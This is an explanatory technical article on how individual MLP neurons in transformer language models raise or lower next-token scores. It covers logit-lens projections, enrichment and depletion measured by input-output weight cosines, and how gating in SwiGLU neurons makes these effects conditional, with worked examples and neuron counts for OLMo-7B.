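# How individual MLP neurons enrich or deplete token predictions in language models, conditionally and unconditionally

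## How does a single neuron change the scores of next tokens?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the model's internal state at one position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the state.

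The added vector is often related to what activated the neuron. It may point in roughly the direction the neuron detected, which strengthens that direction (enrichment), or in the opposite direction, which weakens it (depletion). In most recent open models, a second condition in the context can affect whether this happens and how strongly. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) introduced these terms and used them to classify the neurons of 12 models from the models' weights alone.

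Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers turned from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, which is a good reason to study single neurons again.

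### Tokens, logits and softmax

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257. At every position the model computes one score per token, the logit $z_t$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The exponential makes every probability positive, and the denominator makes them add up to one. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominator cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. The absolute value of a logit therefore means nothing by itself, so a neuron's effect on one token's logit has to be compared with its effect on the logits of other tokens.

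### The residual stream

For each token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every attention head and MLP neuron then adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture standard. In its account, the stream does no processing of its own, and what a component adds stays there unless a later component removes it.

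A neuron "reads" the stream by taking its dot product with a weight vector. This dot product is large when the two point the same way. The neuron "writes" by adding a multiple of another weight vector to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits. It holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the logit of $t$ is the dot product of $u_t$ with the final stream, after one more step.

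That step, normalisation, rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. (Learned per-entry multipliers usually follow, but one can fold them into the weights that come next.) The layers read a rescaled copy, and the stream itself stays unnormalised. So a neuron responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length.

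### Ungated and gated neurons

Write $x$ for the normalised stream that an MLP layer reads. In older models each neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, and it adds

$$f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream. The number $f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$ is the neuron's activation. The layer's whole output is the sum of these terms over its neurons, plus in some models a constant, and this is why it makes sense to talk about one neuron's contribution at all. The function $f$ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth relative of it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied neurons of this ungated kind in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, both of which use the smooth function GELU and also add a learned constant to the dot product before applying it.

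Newer models mostly use gated neurons. These have a third vector, $w_{\text{gate}}$, and add

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(v) = \frac{v}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The activation is now the product of a gate value, which goes through Swish, and a linear input value, which does not. Many papers and code libraries call $w_{\text{in}}$ "up" and $w_{\text{out}}$ "down". This arrangement is called SwiGLU, and GEGLU uses GELU in place of Swish. Among the models that Gerstner and Schütze examined in 2025, the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families use SwiGLU and the Gemma family uses GEGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes gated layers as the default in modern language models and attributes their advantage mainly to faster training.

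Swish is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero. It returns nearly the input itself for large positive inputs (3.93 at 4) and nearly zero for very negative ones (−0.03 at −5). For moderately negative inputs, it dips below zero, giving −0.27 at −1 and reaching a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.3. GELU has a similar but shallower dip.

The gated product can thus be positive or negative, and each sign can arise in two ways. With a gate value of 2, Swish gives 1.76, so an input value of 3 makes the activation 5.28. An input value of −3 makes it −5.28, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector. With a gate value of −1, Swish gives −0.27, so an input value of −3 makes the activation 0.81. An ungated ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing, and an ungated GELU neuron does nearly the same. Because the gate and input signs can combine in four ways, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze,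 2026), a tool for browsing gated neurons, sorts each neuron's text examples by sign combination.

Evidence suggests that the dip can't always be treated as zero, though researchers have often done so. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the role of negative inputs to the activation function by ablation, overwriting part of a network's activity to see how its behavior changes. They concluded that models with smooth activation functions use these negative inputs, in a small subpopulation of neurons, to process syntax.

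### The direct effect on one token

The final residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is linear. So one can follow a single neuron's term through to the logits. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation, let $x_{\text{final}}$ be the stream after the last layer, and let $s$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides it. Then

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}}}{s}, \qquad x_{\text{final}} = a\,w_{\text{out}} + (\text{everything else})$$

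and the neuron's share of the logit is

$$\delta_t = \frac{a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

This is the neuron's direct effect on token $t$. For a gated neuron, the activation $a$ is the product of the two readings above. If the final normalisation also subtracts the mean, that step is linear, so it can be built into $w_{\text{out}}$ beforehand. The dot product $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ depends only on the weights, while $a$ and the scale $s$ vary with the text.

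$\delta_t$ leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers, which also receive its output and may change their own outputs in response. It also treats $s$ as fixed, although $s$ depends on the whole stream, including the neuron's own output. This approximation fails for a few neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe, which act through the final normalisation and make the whole distribution flatter or more peaked.

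Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "again", "later" and "door", whose logits without the neuron are 2, 1 and 0. The neuron's activation is 2, the final scale is 4, and the dot products of $w_{\text{out}}$ with the three unembedding vectors are 2, 4 and 0. Its direct effects are then 1, 2 and 0. The table gives the resulting probabilities next to those for some other possible effects.

| Direct effects on the three logits | New logits | p(again) | p(later) | p(door) |
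|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 2, 2, −1 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| −1, −2, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The neuron raises the logit of "again" by 1, but the probability of "again" falls from 0.665 to 0.488 because the logit of "later" rises more. A neuron that left the logit of "again" unchanged, raised that of "later" by 1 and lowered that of "door" by 1 would have had the same effect on the probabilities. The last row shows the original neuron with its activation flipped from 2 to −2, as can happen with a gated neuron. This lowers the logit of "again" by 1 but leaves its probability unchanged.

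The exact rule, with $p_s$ for the probabilities before the neuron's contribution, is

$$\Delta \log p_t = \delta_t - \log \sum_s p_s\, e^{\delta_s}$$

A token gains probability only if its direct effect exceeds the second term, a kind of average over the whole vocabulary that gives the most weight to tokens that were already likely. "Promoting" a token usually means raising its score, which therefore doesn't guarantee that it becomes more likely. Comparing two tokens avoids this problem, because $\delta_a - \delta_b$ is the change in their log odds regardless of how the scores of other tokens change.

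### Promoting concepts

Treating MLP neurons as additions to token scores goes back to work on ungated models. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits each layer's output into one term per neuron, as above, and separates a static score for each token (the dot product of the output vector and the token vector) from a coefficient that depends on the input (the activation). Each neuron then multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by the exponential of their product. The paper's claim that a positive product increases the token's probability is slightly too strong, as the third row of the table shows.

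To test whether the static scores are meaningful, graduate students in language processing examined ten randomly chosen output vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They looked at the 30 top-scoring tokens of each vector and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In WikiLM, they could assign 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with matching statistics. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. Typical concepts were food and drink, and relative pronouns. The summed output of a whole layer was much harder to interpret. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, the students could assign only 19.7% of its top tokens to a concept in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2.

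Geva and colleagues also asked whether layers build a prediction by raising the right token's score or by lowering its rivals' scores. In a larger GPT-2, they looked at the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. When an MLP layer moved the model's eventual choice into first place permanently, those neurons gave that token a mean score of 1.3. When a layer displaced the leading candidate, they gave that candidate a mean score of 0.1. On average, then, they barely changed the displaced candidate's score, and it lost first place because other tokens gained. Geva and colleagues concluded that layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. The WikiLM results are much weaker evidence, with means near zero in both cases. Even in GPT-2, individual scores went as low as −4.9, so single neurons do sometimes strongly lower a token's score.

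Both models are ungated, and their activations are almost never strongly negative, so the tokens that score highest on a neuron's output vector are the ones it promotes when it fires. In a gated neuron, however, reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so the sign of the output vector alone does not separate the promoted tokens from the suppressed ones.

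### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

The static score of a token $t$ for any vector $w$ in the same space as the residual stream is $w \cdot u_t$, which can be computed without any text. When all tokens are sorted by this score, the two ends of the list roughly describe the vector in words. Gerstner and Schütze did this for all three weight vectors of a neuron in their 2025 case studies. For an output vector, the list shows which logits move together and which move in the opposite direction. For a reading vector, it shows which next-token guesses would raise or lower the reading if they were present in the stream.

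This technique derives from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream in the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. On GPT-2, this often produced sensible guesses that later layers refined. After "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers predicted "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma.

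This isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate the residual stream at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but applying the unembedding to its intermediate vectors would then give nonsense. The coordinates probably stay roughly stable because each layer only adds to the stream, and because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

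Feature directions are only roughly stable across layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. In the paper's example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that the same feature may have a different direction in different layers. If so, an early neuron may write a direction that later layers use to represent "again", even though that direction has a small dot product with the unembedding vector of "again".

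For this reason, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, since the residual stream lines up best with the unembedding from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-2-2B they also used layer 4, reasoning that Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so even early vectors have some relation to it. They also found a limit that has little to do with depth. A neuron's vector can mix several concepts, and one way to try to recover them is to read its token list in batches. On Gemma-2, descriptions based on these batches predicted what activates the neuron no better than chance.

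Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tries to correct for the drift with a "Jacobian lens". For each layer, the method estimates how a small change to the residual stream at that layer alters the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then applies this average map before the unembedding. This recovers readable content from layers where the plain logit lens gives none, but in roughly the first third of the model the readouts are still mostly noise.

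## What does it mean to enrich or deplete a token?

Token lists for a neuron's input and output vectors describe what makes it fire and what it then writes, but neither list shows how the two are related. According to Gerstner and Schütze's paper on GLUScope, many earlier studies of single neurons look for the texts that activate a neuron, others look at the effect of its output, and only a few compare input with output. Enrichment and depletion are names for two results of that comparison.

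### The cosine of input and output weights

An ungated neuron is the simpler case because it reads only one direction. Take a neuron that uses ReLU and adds no constant. It fires when the normalised stream $x$ has a positive dot product with $w_{\text{in}}$, and it then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, with $a = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. To find out what this does to the detected direction, measure the added vector along $w_{\text{in}}$:

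$$\frac{w_{\text{in}}}{\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert} \cdot a\,w_{\text{out}} \;=\; a\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When the neuron fires, its activation and the length of $w_{\text{out}}$ are both positive, so the sign of the cosine determines whether the detected direction grows or shrinks.

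Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a residual stream that represents "review" as the next token. Suppose $w_{\text{in}}$ lies along the "review" direction, so the neuron fires. With a cosine near 1, it writes more "review", which is enrichment. With a cosine near 0, it writes something else and leaves the "review" component roughly unchanged. With a cosine near −1, it writes "minus review", which is depletion.

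Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines in GPT-2 stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. Gerstner and Schütze found almost no values near 1 or −1 in gated models, so they count any cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero, a cutoff they call relatively permissive.

A cosine cutoff of 0.5 is permissive in one sense, because it admits neurons whose output is mostly perpendicular to their input direction. An output vector of length 1 with cosine $c$ has a part of length $|c|$ along the input direction and a part of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ perpendicular to it, so at a cosine of 0.5 the perpendicular part has length 0.87. But 0.5 is also very far from chance. The residual stream of OLMo-7B has 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

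### Enrichment is different from promotion

Promoting a token means raising its score, which depends only on what the neuron writes. Enrichment depends on how what the neuron writes compares with what it reads. For example, a neuron can detect "minus review", which Gerstner and Schütze describe as the information that "review" is not the next token. Strengthening that information counts as enrichment even though it lowers the score of "review", and weakening it counts as depletion even though it raises the score.

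The table shows the four combinations for ReLU neurons. The "review" direction and the input vectors have length 1, the output vectors have length 0.5, and the stream starts with a "review" component of 3 or −3. (Normalisation is left out to keep the numbers simple.)

| Neuron detects | Neuron writes | Cosine | "Review" component | Relation to the input | Effect on the score of "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
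| review | review | 1 | 3 → 4.5 | enrichment | promotes a token already favoured |
| review | minus review | −1 | 3 → 1.5 | depletion | suppresses a token already favoured |
| minus review | review | −1 | −3 → −1.5 | depletion | restores a token that was pushed down |
| minus review | minus review | 1 | −3 → −4.5 | enrichment | pushes a disfavoured token down further |

Enrichment moves the component away from zero, and depletion moves it towards zero. Promotion increases the component and suppression decreases it, whatever its sign. A depletion neuron therefore raises a token's score whenever it detects that the component is negative.

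This seems to happen in real models. Gerstner and Schütze describe a gated neuron in OLMo-7B whose input and output weights have a cosine of −0.58. Its reading vectors test for the absence of "these" and the presence of predictions such as "today" and "nowadays", and when the neuron fires, it promotes "these". This makes sense in a text about current times, which might continue with "these days". They note that depletion neurons always involve at least an apparent conflict between the model's current prediction and what the neuron promotes.

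A model may need to restore a token because of superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions. The directions of these concepts can't all be perpendicular, so writing one concept can accidentally push down an unrelated token. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that a depletion neuron for "again" sometimes corrects these accidents. They base this hypothesis on the neuron's weights and the texts that activate it.

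"Pushed down" also needs a reference point, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every $u_t$ also leaves them unchanged, and a negative dot product with the final stream then means that the token's logit is below the vocabulary's average. Without this step, a token with a negative logit could still be the most likely prediction.

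### From directions to tokens

The weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are directions, and a positive cosine between them means that the neuron strengthens the direction it reads. This cosine alone doesn't determine whether the neuron strengthens a particular token, because the token has its own direction, the unembedding vector $u_t$.

Suppose the stream moves slightly towards token $t$, so that $x$ becomes $x + \varepsilon u_t$. If the ReLU neuron is already firing, its activation rises by $\varepsilon\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_t)$. With $s$ again standing for the scale of the final normalisation, its direct effect on the token's logit changes by

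$$\Delta\delta_t = \frac{\varepsilon\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_t)(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

A neuron enriches the token $t$ if the product of $w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_t$ and $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ is positive, because support for $t$ then leads to more support for $t$. It depletes $t$ if the product is negative. Both dot products have to be clearly different from zero, since a neuron with a large $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ and a negligible $w_{\text{in}} \cdot u_t$ promotes or suppresses the token without detecting it.

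The cosine of the weights doesn't determine the sign of this product. The dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is a sum of such products, one for each of thousands of perpendicular directions in the stream. Since $u_t$ is only one of those directions, its term can easily be negative even when the total is positive.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Put the unembedding vector of "review" at 0 degrees, $w_{\text{in}}$ at 60 degrees and $w_{\text{out}}$ at 105 degrees. The two weight vectors are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71 and the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron. Its input vector has a cosine of 0.5 with "review", so support for "review" helps to activate it. But its output vector has a cosine of −0.26 with "review", so the neuron lowers the score of "review" when it fires.

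A positive cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ guarantees that a neuron enriches a token it detects only if the angle between $u_t$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ and the angle between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ add up to less than 90 degrees. At the cutoff of 0.5, the weights are 60 degrees apart, so $w_{\text{in}}$ must be within 30 degrees of the token's vector, a cosine above 0.87. At 0.8, near the top of the range in GPT-2, $w_{\text{in}}$ still needs a cosine above 0.6 with the token's vector. This is a demanding condition for a vector that mixes concepts, because an equal mixture of just two perpendicular directions is already 45 degrees from each.

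A neuron can also enrich a token when the cosine between its input and output weights is zero. If $w_{\text{in}} = (1,0)$, $w_{\text{out}} = (0,1)$ and $u_t = (1,1)$, the weights are perpendicular, but both have a dot product of 1 with the token's vector. Gerstner and Schütze use the same geometry to explain how a gated neuron's two reading vectors can be perpendicular and still test for the same concept. They warn against treating mathematical similarity between weights as a one-to-one measure of similarity in meaning.

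Their appendix illustrates the problem with two neurons of OLMo-7B. Both fall in the class whose output is roughly unrelated to the input by the cosine cutoff. In the first, from layer 29, "YouTube" is the top token for the reading vectors but almost the bottom token for the output vector, which promotes tokens such as "views" and "channels". At the level of tokens, this neuron depletes "YouTube" in favor of related words. The second, from layer 30, reacts to both "Afghanistan" and "Virginia". When it activates on "Afghanistan", it promotes word pieces such as "af" and "ghan" and lowers "Virginia". So one neuron seems to enrich one of the things it detects and deplete another, and the two contributions would partly cancel in the cosine. These descriptions come from quick readings of token lists, so they show what the weights allow more than what the neurons usually do.

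A neuron that serves several concepts raises another difficulty. Avrahamy and colleagues split neurons' weight vectors into components that each correspond to a group of tokens. Different inputs activate a neuron through different components of its input vector, but every component of its output vector contributes to the output whenever the neuron fires. Removing one component from the output vector made that component's tokens 87 to 90% less frequent among those the neuron promoted. Removing a different component made the first component's tokens 14 to 24% more frequent, perhaps because there was less competition.

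A neuron that fires because of "review" thus also writes every other concept in its output vector. In another context, it may fire because of something else and still promote "review". The same weights would then enrich "review" in the first context but only promote it in the second. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this kind of context-dependent mixing as one of two main challenges for reading a network's weights directly.

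### Why "enrichment"?

Gerstner and Schütze chose "enrichment" and "depletion" over "increase" and "reduction" because a neuron never writes exactly the direction it reads. Their example is a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". If the two directions are similar enough, their cosine is positive and the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron, even though it adds new information. For cases in which the output means the same as the input, they suggest "magnification". "Amplification" would have the same drawback as "increase", since it suggests that the neuron outputs a stronger copy of what it read.

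Researchers studying factual recall had already used "enrichment" for a stage in which a model adds related concepts to its representation of a subject, and Gerstner and Schütze suspect that many of their enrichment neurons do this. For example, a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Thailand", and the top tokens of its output vector include "Thailand" but also "Buddha" and "Buddhist". The late-layer enrichment neurons they studied look more like magnification, because their output has the same meaning as what they detect. The cosine can't distinguish these two cases, because it measures only how much of the output lies along the input direction, and the perpendicular remainder might be related information, something unrelated or noise.

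The "Thailand" neuron also shows that "the token" can mean either a token already in the text or a candidate for the next position. The neuron's token list comes from the embedding matrix, which represents the words of the text, not from the unembedding matrix. Strengthening "Thailand" in layer 4 develops the model's representation of a word it has just processed. This need not make "Thailand" more likely as the next word, and usually shouldn't, since texts seldom repeat a word immediately. The formula for $\Delta\delta_t$ covers only candidates for the next position.

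### An early remark about deleting information

Elhage and colleagues arrived at the idea behind depletion in 2021, before it had that name, by considering how much room the residual stream has. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers that might read what the earlier ones wrote. Information stays in the stream until something removes it, so room should be scarce.

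They reported hints that some neurons and attention heads manage this memory by reading information and writing its negative. Their evidence for neurons was that some have input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, which they took as a possible sign of deletion. They added that such mechanisms might also delete information conditionally. All of this is in a short side note in a paper mostly about models without MLP layers.

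Gerstner and Schütze quote the remark about conditional deletion but credit it to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues. This looks like a mistake, because the quote is from the 2021 paper. In their later paper on GLUScope, they credit the idea of comparing input and output weights to the 2021 paper and to Gurnee and colleagues, who computed the cosines for GPT-2 but did not interpret them.

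Deletion is a stronger claim than depletion. Let $\sigma$ be the number by which the normalisation before the MLP layer divides the stream, and assume that it does not subtract the mean. When the ReLU neuron fires, it multiplies the stream's component along $w_{\text{in}}$ by

$$1 + \frac{\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})}{\sigma}$$

If the two lengths multiply to 2, the cosine is −0.8 and $\sigma$ is 10, then the fraction is −0.16 and the factor is 0.84. The neuron therefore removes 16% of the component it detected. A fraction of −1 would delete the component completely, and a lower one would reverse it, turning "review" into "minus review". A very negative cosine is compatible with all three outcomes, because the result also depends on the lengths of the vectors and the size of the stream. Since $\sigma$ varies with the text, a neuron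 that exactly deletes a component in one context will remove too much or too little of it in others.

Even this simple neuron is conditional in a weak sense. It weakens "review" when "review" is present, and does nothing when the stream contains "minus review", because ReLU then returns zero. But it has no second condition, such as the text calling for a verb, to limit when it removes "review". A gated neuron can have one, because its gate weights can read a different direction.

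## How does the gate make the effect conditional?

A gated neuron takes two readings of the normalised stream $x$, a gate reading $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and an input reading $h = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and adds $\text{Swish}(g)\,h\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. For the same input reading, it can write a lot, nothing, or a little in the opposite direction, depending on the gate reading. Something else in the context can switch the effect on and off if the gate vector is perpendicular to the direction that the neuron changes. When the gate vector points along that direction, the neuron detects only that direction.

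### The same neuron with two different gates

Take two axes of the stream, one for "review" as the next token and one for "verb expected", the pair that Gerstner and Schütze use to explain their classes. The state (2, 2) contains evidence for "review" and for a verb, and (−2, 2) contains evidence against "review" and for a verb. Let $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (-0.2, 0)$. Their cosine is −1, so this is a depletion neuron. The table shows how much it adds to the "review" component with two different gate vectors. (Normalisation is again left out.)

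| State | Evidence on "review" | Evidence on a verb | Change with gate (0, 1) | Change with gate (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | for | for | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| (2, 0) | for | none | 0 | −0.70 |
| (−2, 2) | against | for | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| (2, −0.5) | for | weakly against | +0.08 | −0.70 |

In the first row, both gates read 2. Swish(2) is 1.76, the input reading is 2, and 1.76 × 2 × (−0.2) is −0.70.

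With the gate on the verb axis, the neuron weakens "review" only when the stream contains evidence for a verb. At (2, 0) the gate reading is zero, so the neuron writes nothing, no matter how strong the evidence for "review" is. At (−2, 2) the gate is open and the neuron adds 0.70, which depletes "minus review".

With the gate on the "review" axis, evidence about verbs makes no difference. The neuron subtracts 0.70 whenever the "review" component is 2 and writes very little when that component is −2.

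Changing $w_{\text{out}}$ to (0.2, 0) turns both versions into enrichment neurons and flips every sign in the table. With the gate on the verb axis, the neuron adds 0.70 to "review" at (2, 2) and subtracts 0.70 at (−2, 2), so it strengthens the existing evidence for or against "review". With the gate on the "review" axis, it adds 0.70 at (2, 0), where there is no evidence for a verb.

### A slightly negative gate reading reverses the effect

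At (2, −0.5), the conditional depletion neuron strengthens "review" a little. To see why, put the activation $\text{Swish}(g)\,h$ into the earlier formula for what a neuron writes along its input direction:

$$ \text{Swish}(g)\; h\; \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$$

The neuron strengthens the direction if this change has the same sign as $h$, so the outcome depends on the sign of $\text{Swish}(g)$ times the cosine. With a positive gate reading, a positive cosine means enrichment and a negative cosine means depletion. With a negative gate reading, Swish is also negative, so these effects are reversed. At (2, −0.5), the gate reading is −0.5 and Swish is −0.19, so the neuron adds 0.08 to "review" instead of subtracting from it.

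The rule holds for any gate direction. It also explains the −0.10 in the table, where the gate lies on the "review" axis and its value before Swish is −2. Swish returns −0.24, and the neuron moves "review" from −2 to −2.10, so a depletion neuron slightly strengthens "minus review".

The reversed effect stays small because Swish never goes below about −0.28. With an input reading of 2 and this output vector, the neuron can add at most 0.11 to "review", while the amount it can subtract grows without limit as the gate reading rises. Strongly negative gate readings bring the reversed effect back towards zero (0.01 at a reading of −5). In models that use GELU, the activation's minimum is only about −0.17, so the neuron can add at most 0.07.

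Models seem to use these reversed writes, even though they are small. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* set negative gate readings to zero and left positive ones alone, which in a gated neuron removes exactly the reversed writes. It did this to a small group of neurons in each layer, chosen because their gate readings were distributed very differently from a bell curve. Changing 2% of neurons doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5% was enough to double it in Qwen3 8B. Changing just 1% clearly reduced the models' preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones.

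Equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage, so a typical neuron's reversed writes matter much less. The paper did not compare input and output weights, so it doesn't show whether the affected neurons enrich or deplete anything. Gerstner and Schütze describe one depletion neuron for "again" that appears to use negative Swish values to strengthen that token, but they did not intervene on it.

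### Acting on one side or on both

The position of the gate also determines how the effect grows with the strength of the detected direction. Let $r$ be the "review" component. If the gate and input vectors are both (1, 0), both readings equal $r$, and the activation is

$$r\,\text{Swish}(r) = \frac{r^2}{1+e^{-r}}$$

This activation is never negative. It is 0.73 at $r = 1$, 3.5 at 2 and 15.7 at 4, so for larger values, doubling $r$ roughly quadruples the activation. For negative $r$, the activation peaks at 0.48 near $r = −2.2$, then falls toward zero as $r$ becomes more negative. The neuron therefore responds almost entirely to positive $r$, and its response is roughly quadratic, much like that of an ungated neuron whose activation function is the square of ReLU.

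If the gate vector is (0, 1), the gate reading $g$ doesn't depend on $r$, and the activation is $\text{Swish}(g)\,r$. While the gate is open, the activation is linear in $r$, with the same slope, $\text{Swish}(g)$, for positive and negative $r$.

With its gate on the verb axis and a gate reading of 2, the example neuron removes 35% of the "review" component, whatever the component's size or sign. With its gate on the "review" axis, the share it removes grows with the component, from 15% of a component of 1 to 35% of a component of 2 and 79% of a component of 4. If the component is larger than about 5, the neuron removes more than all of it and reverses its sign. So an unconditional depletion neuron reduces weak evidence only slightly and strong evidence heavily, and an unconditional enrichment neuron amplifies strong evidence by a larger factor than weak evidence.

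Some evidence suggests that real neurons act on both sides. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that strong activations of gated neurons mostly come with a positive gate reading, and that positive and negative input readings are about equally common among them. The paper's plot of this shows a single neuron from Gemma 3 4B. Gerstner and Schütze found less balance in their case studies, where many neurons had a much larger peak activation with one sign than with the other. They had chosen these neurons for their clear effects on tokens, and in several of them the gate and input vectors partly overlap, which makes a neuron more one-sided.

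The linear and quadratic approximations hold only when the gate reading is large enough for Swish to return roughly its input. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured how often this happens in two very small SwiGLU models, with 9 and 30 million parameters. Only 2.7% and 5.0% of gate readings were above 0.88, but these accounted for 49% and 55% of the sum of squared activations.

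Ge and colleagues also trained models with a gate function that falls back to zero for large readings, and their loss was within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. An aligned neuron could not have a quadratic effect with such a gate. So, at least at this scale, the quadratic growth is a by-product of Swish that language modelling doesn't require.

### Six classes from two cosines

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ and the absolute value of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$. The sign of the first cosine separates enrichment from depletion. They ignore the sign of the second because reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips it without changing the neuron's output.

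Changing the sign of the gate vector changes the neuron's behavior. In the example, flipping $w_{\text{gate}}$ from (0, 1) to (0, −1) gives a neuron that depletes "review" when a verb is unlikely. The neuron stays in the same class because the classes depend on whether the gate reads a separate direction, but not on which end of that direction opens the gate.

A cutoff of 0.5 for both numbers gives six classes. The paper calls two of them "enrichment" and "depletion", and this report adds "unconditional" to distinguish them from the conditional ones. The counts are for OLMo-7B.

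| Class | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine, sign ignored | Neurons | Of these, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 236 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 | 674 |
| Unconditional depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 604 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 | 44 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 128 |
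| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 192,377 | – |

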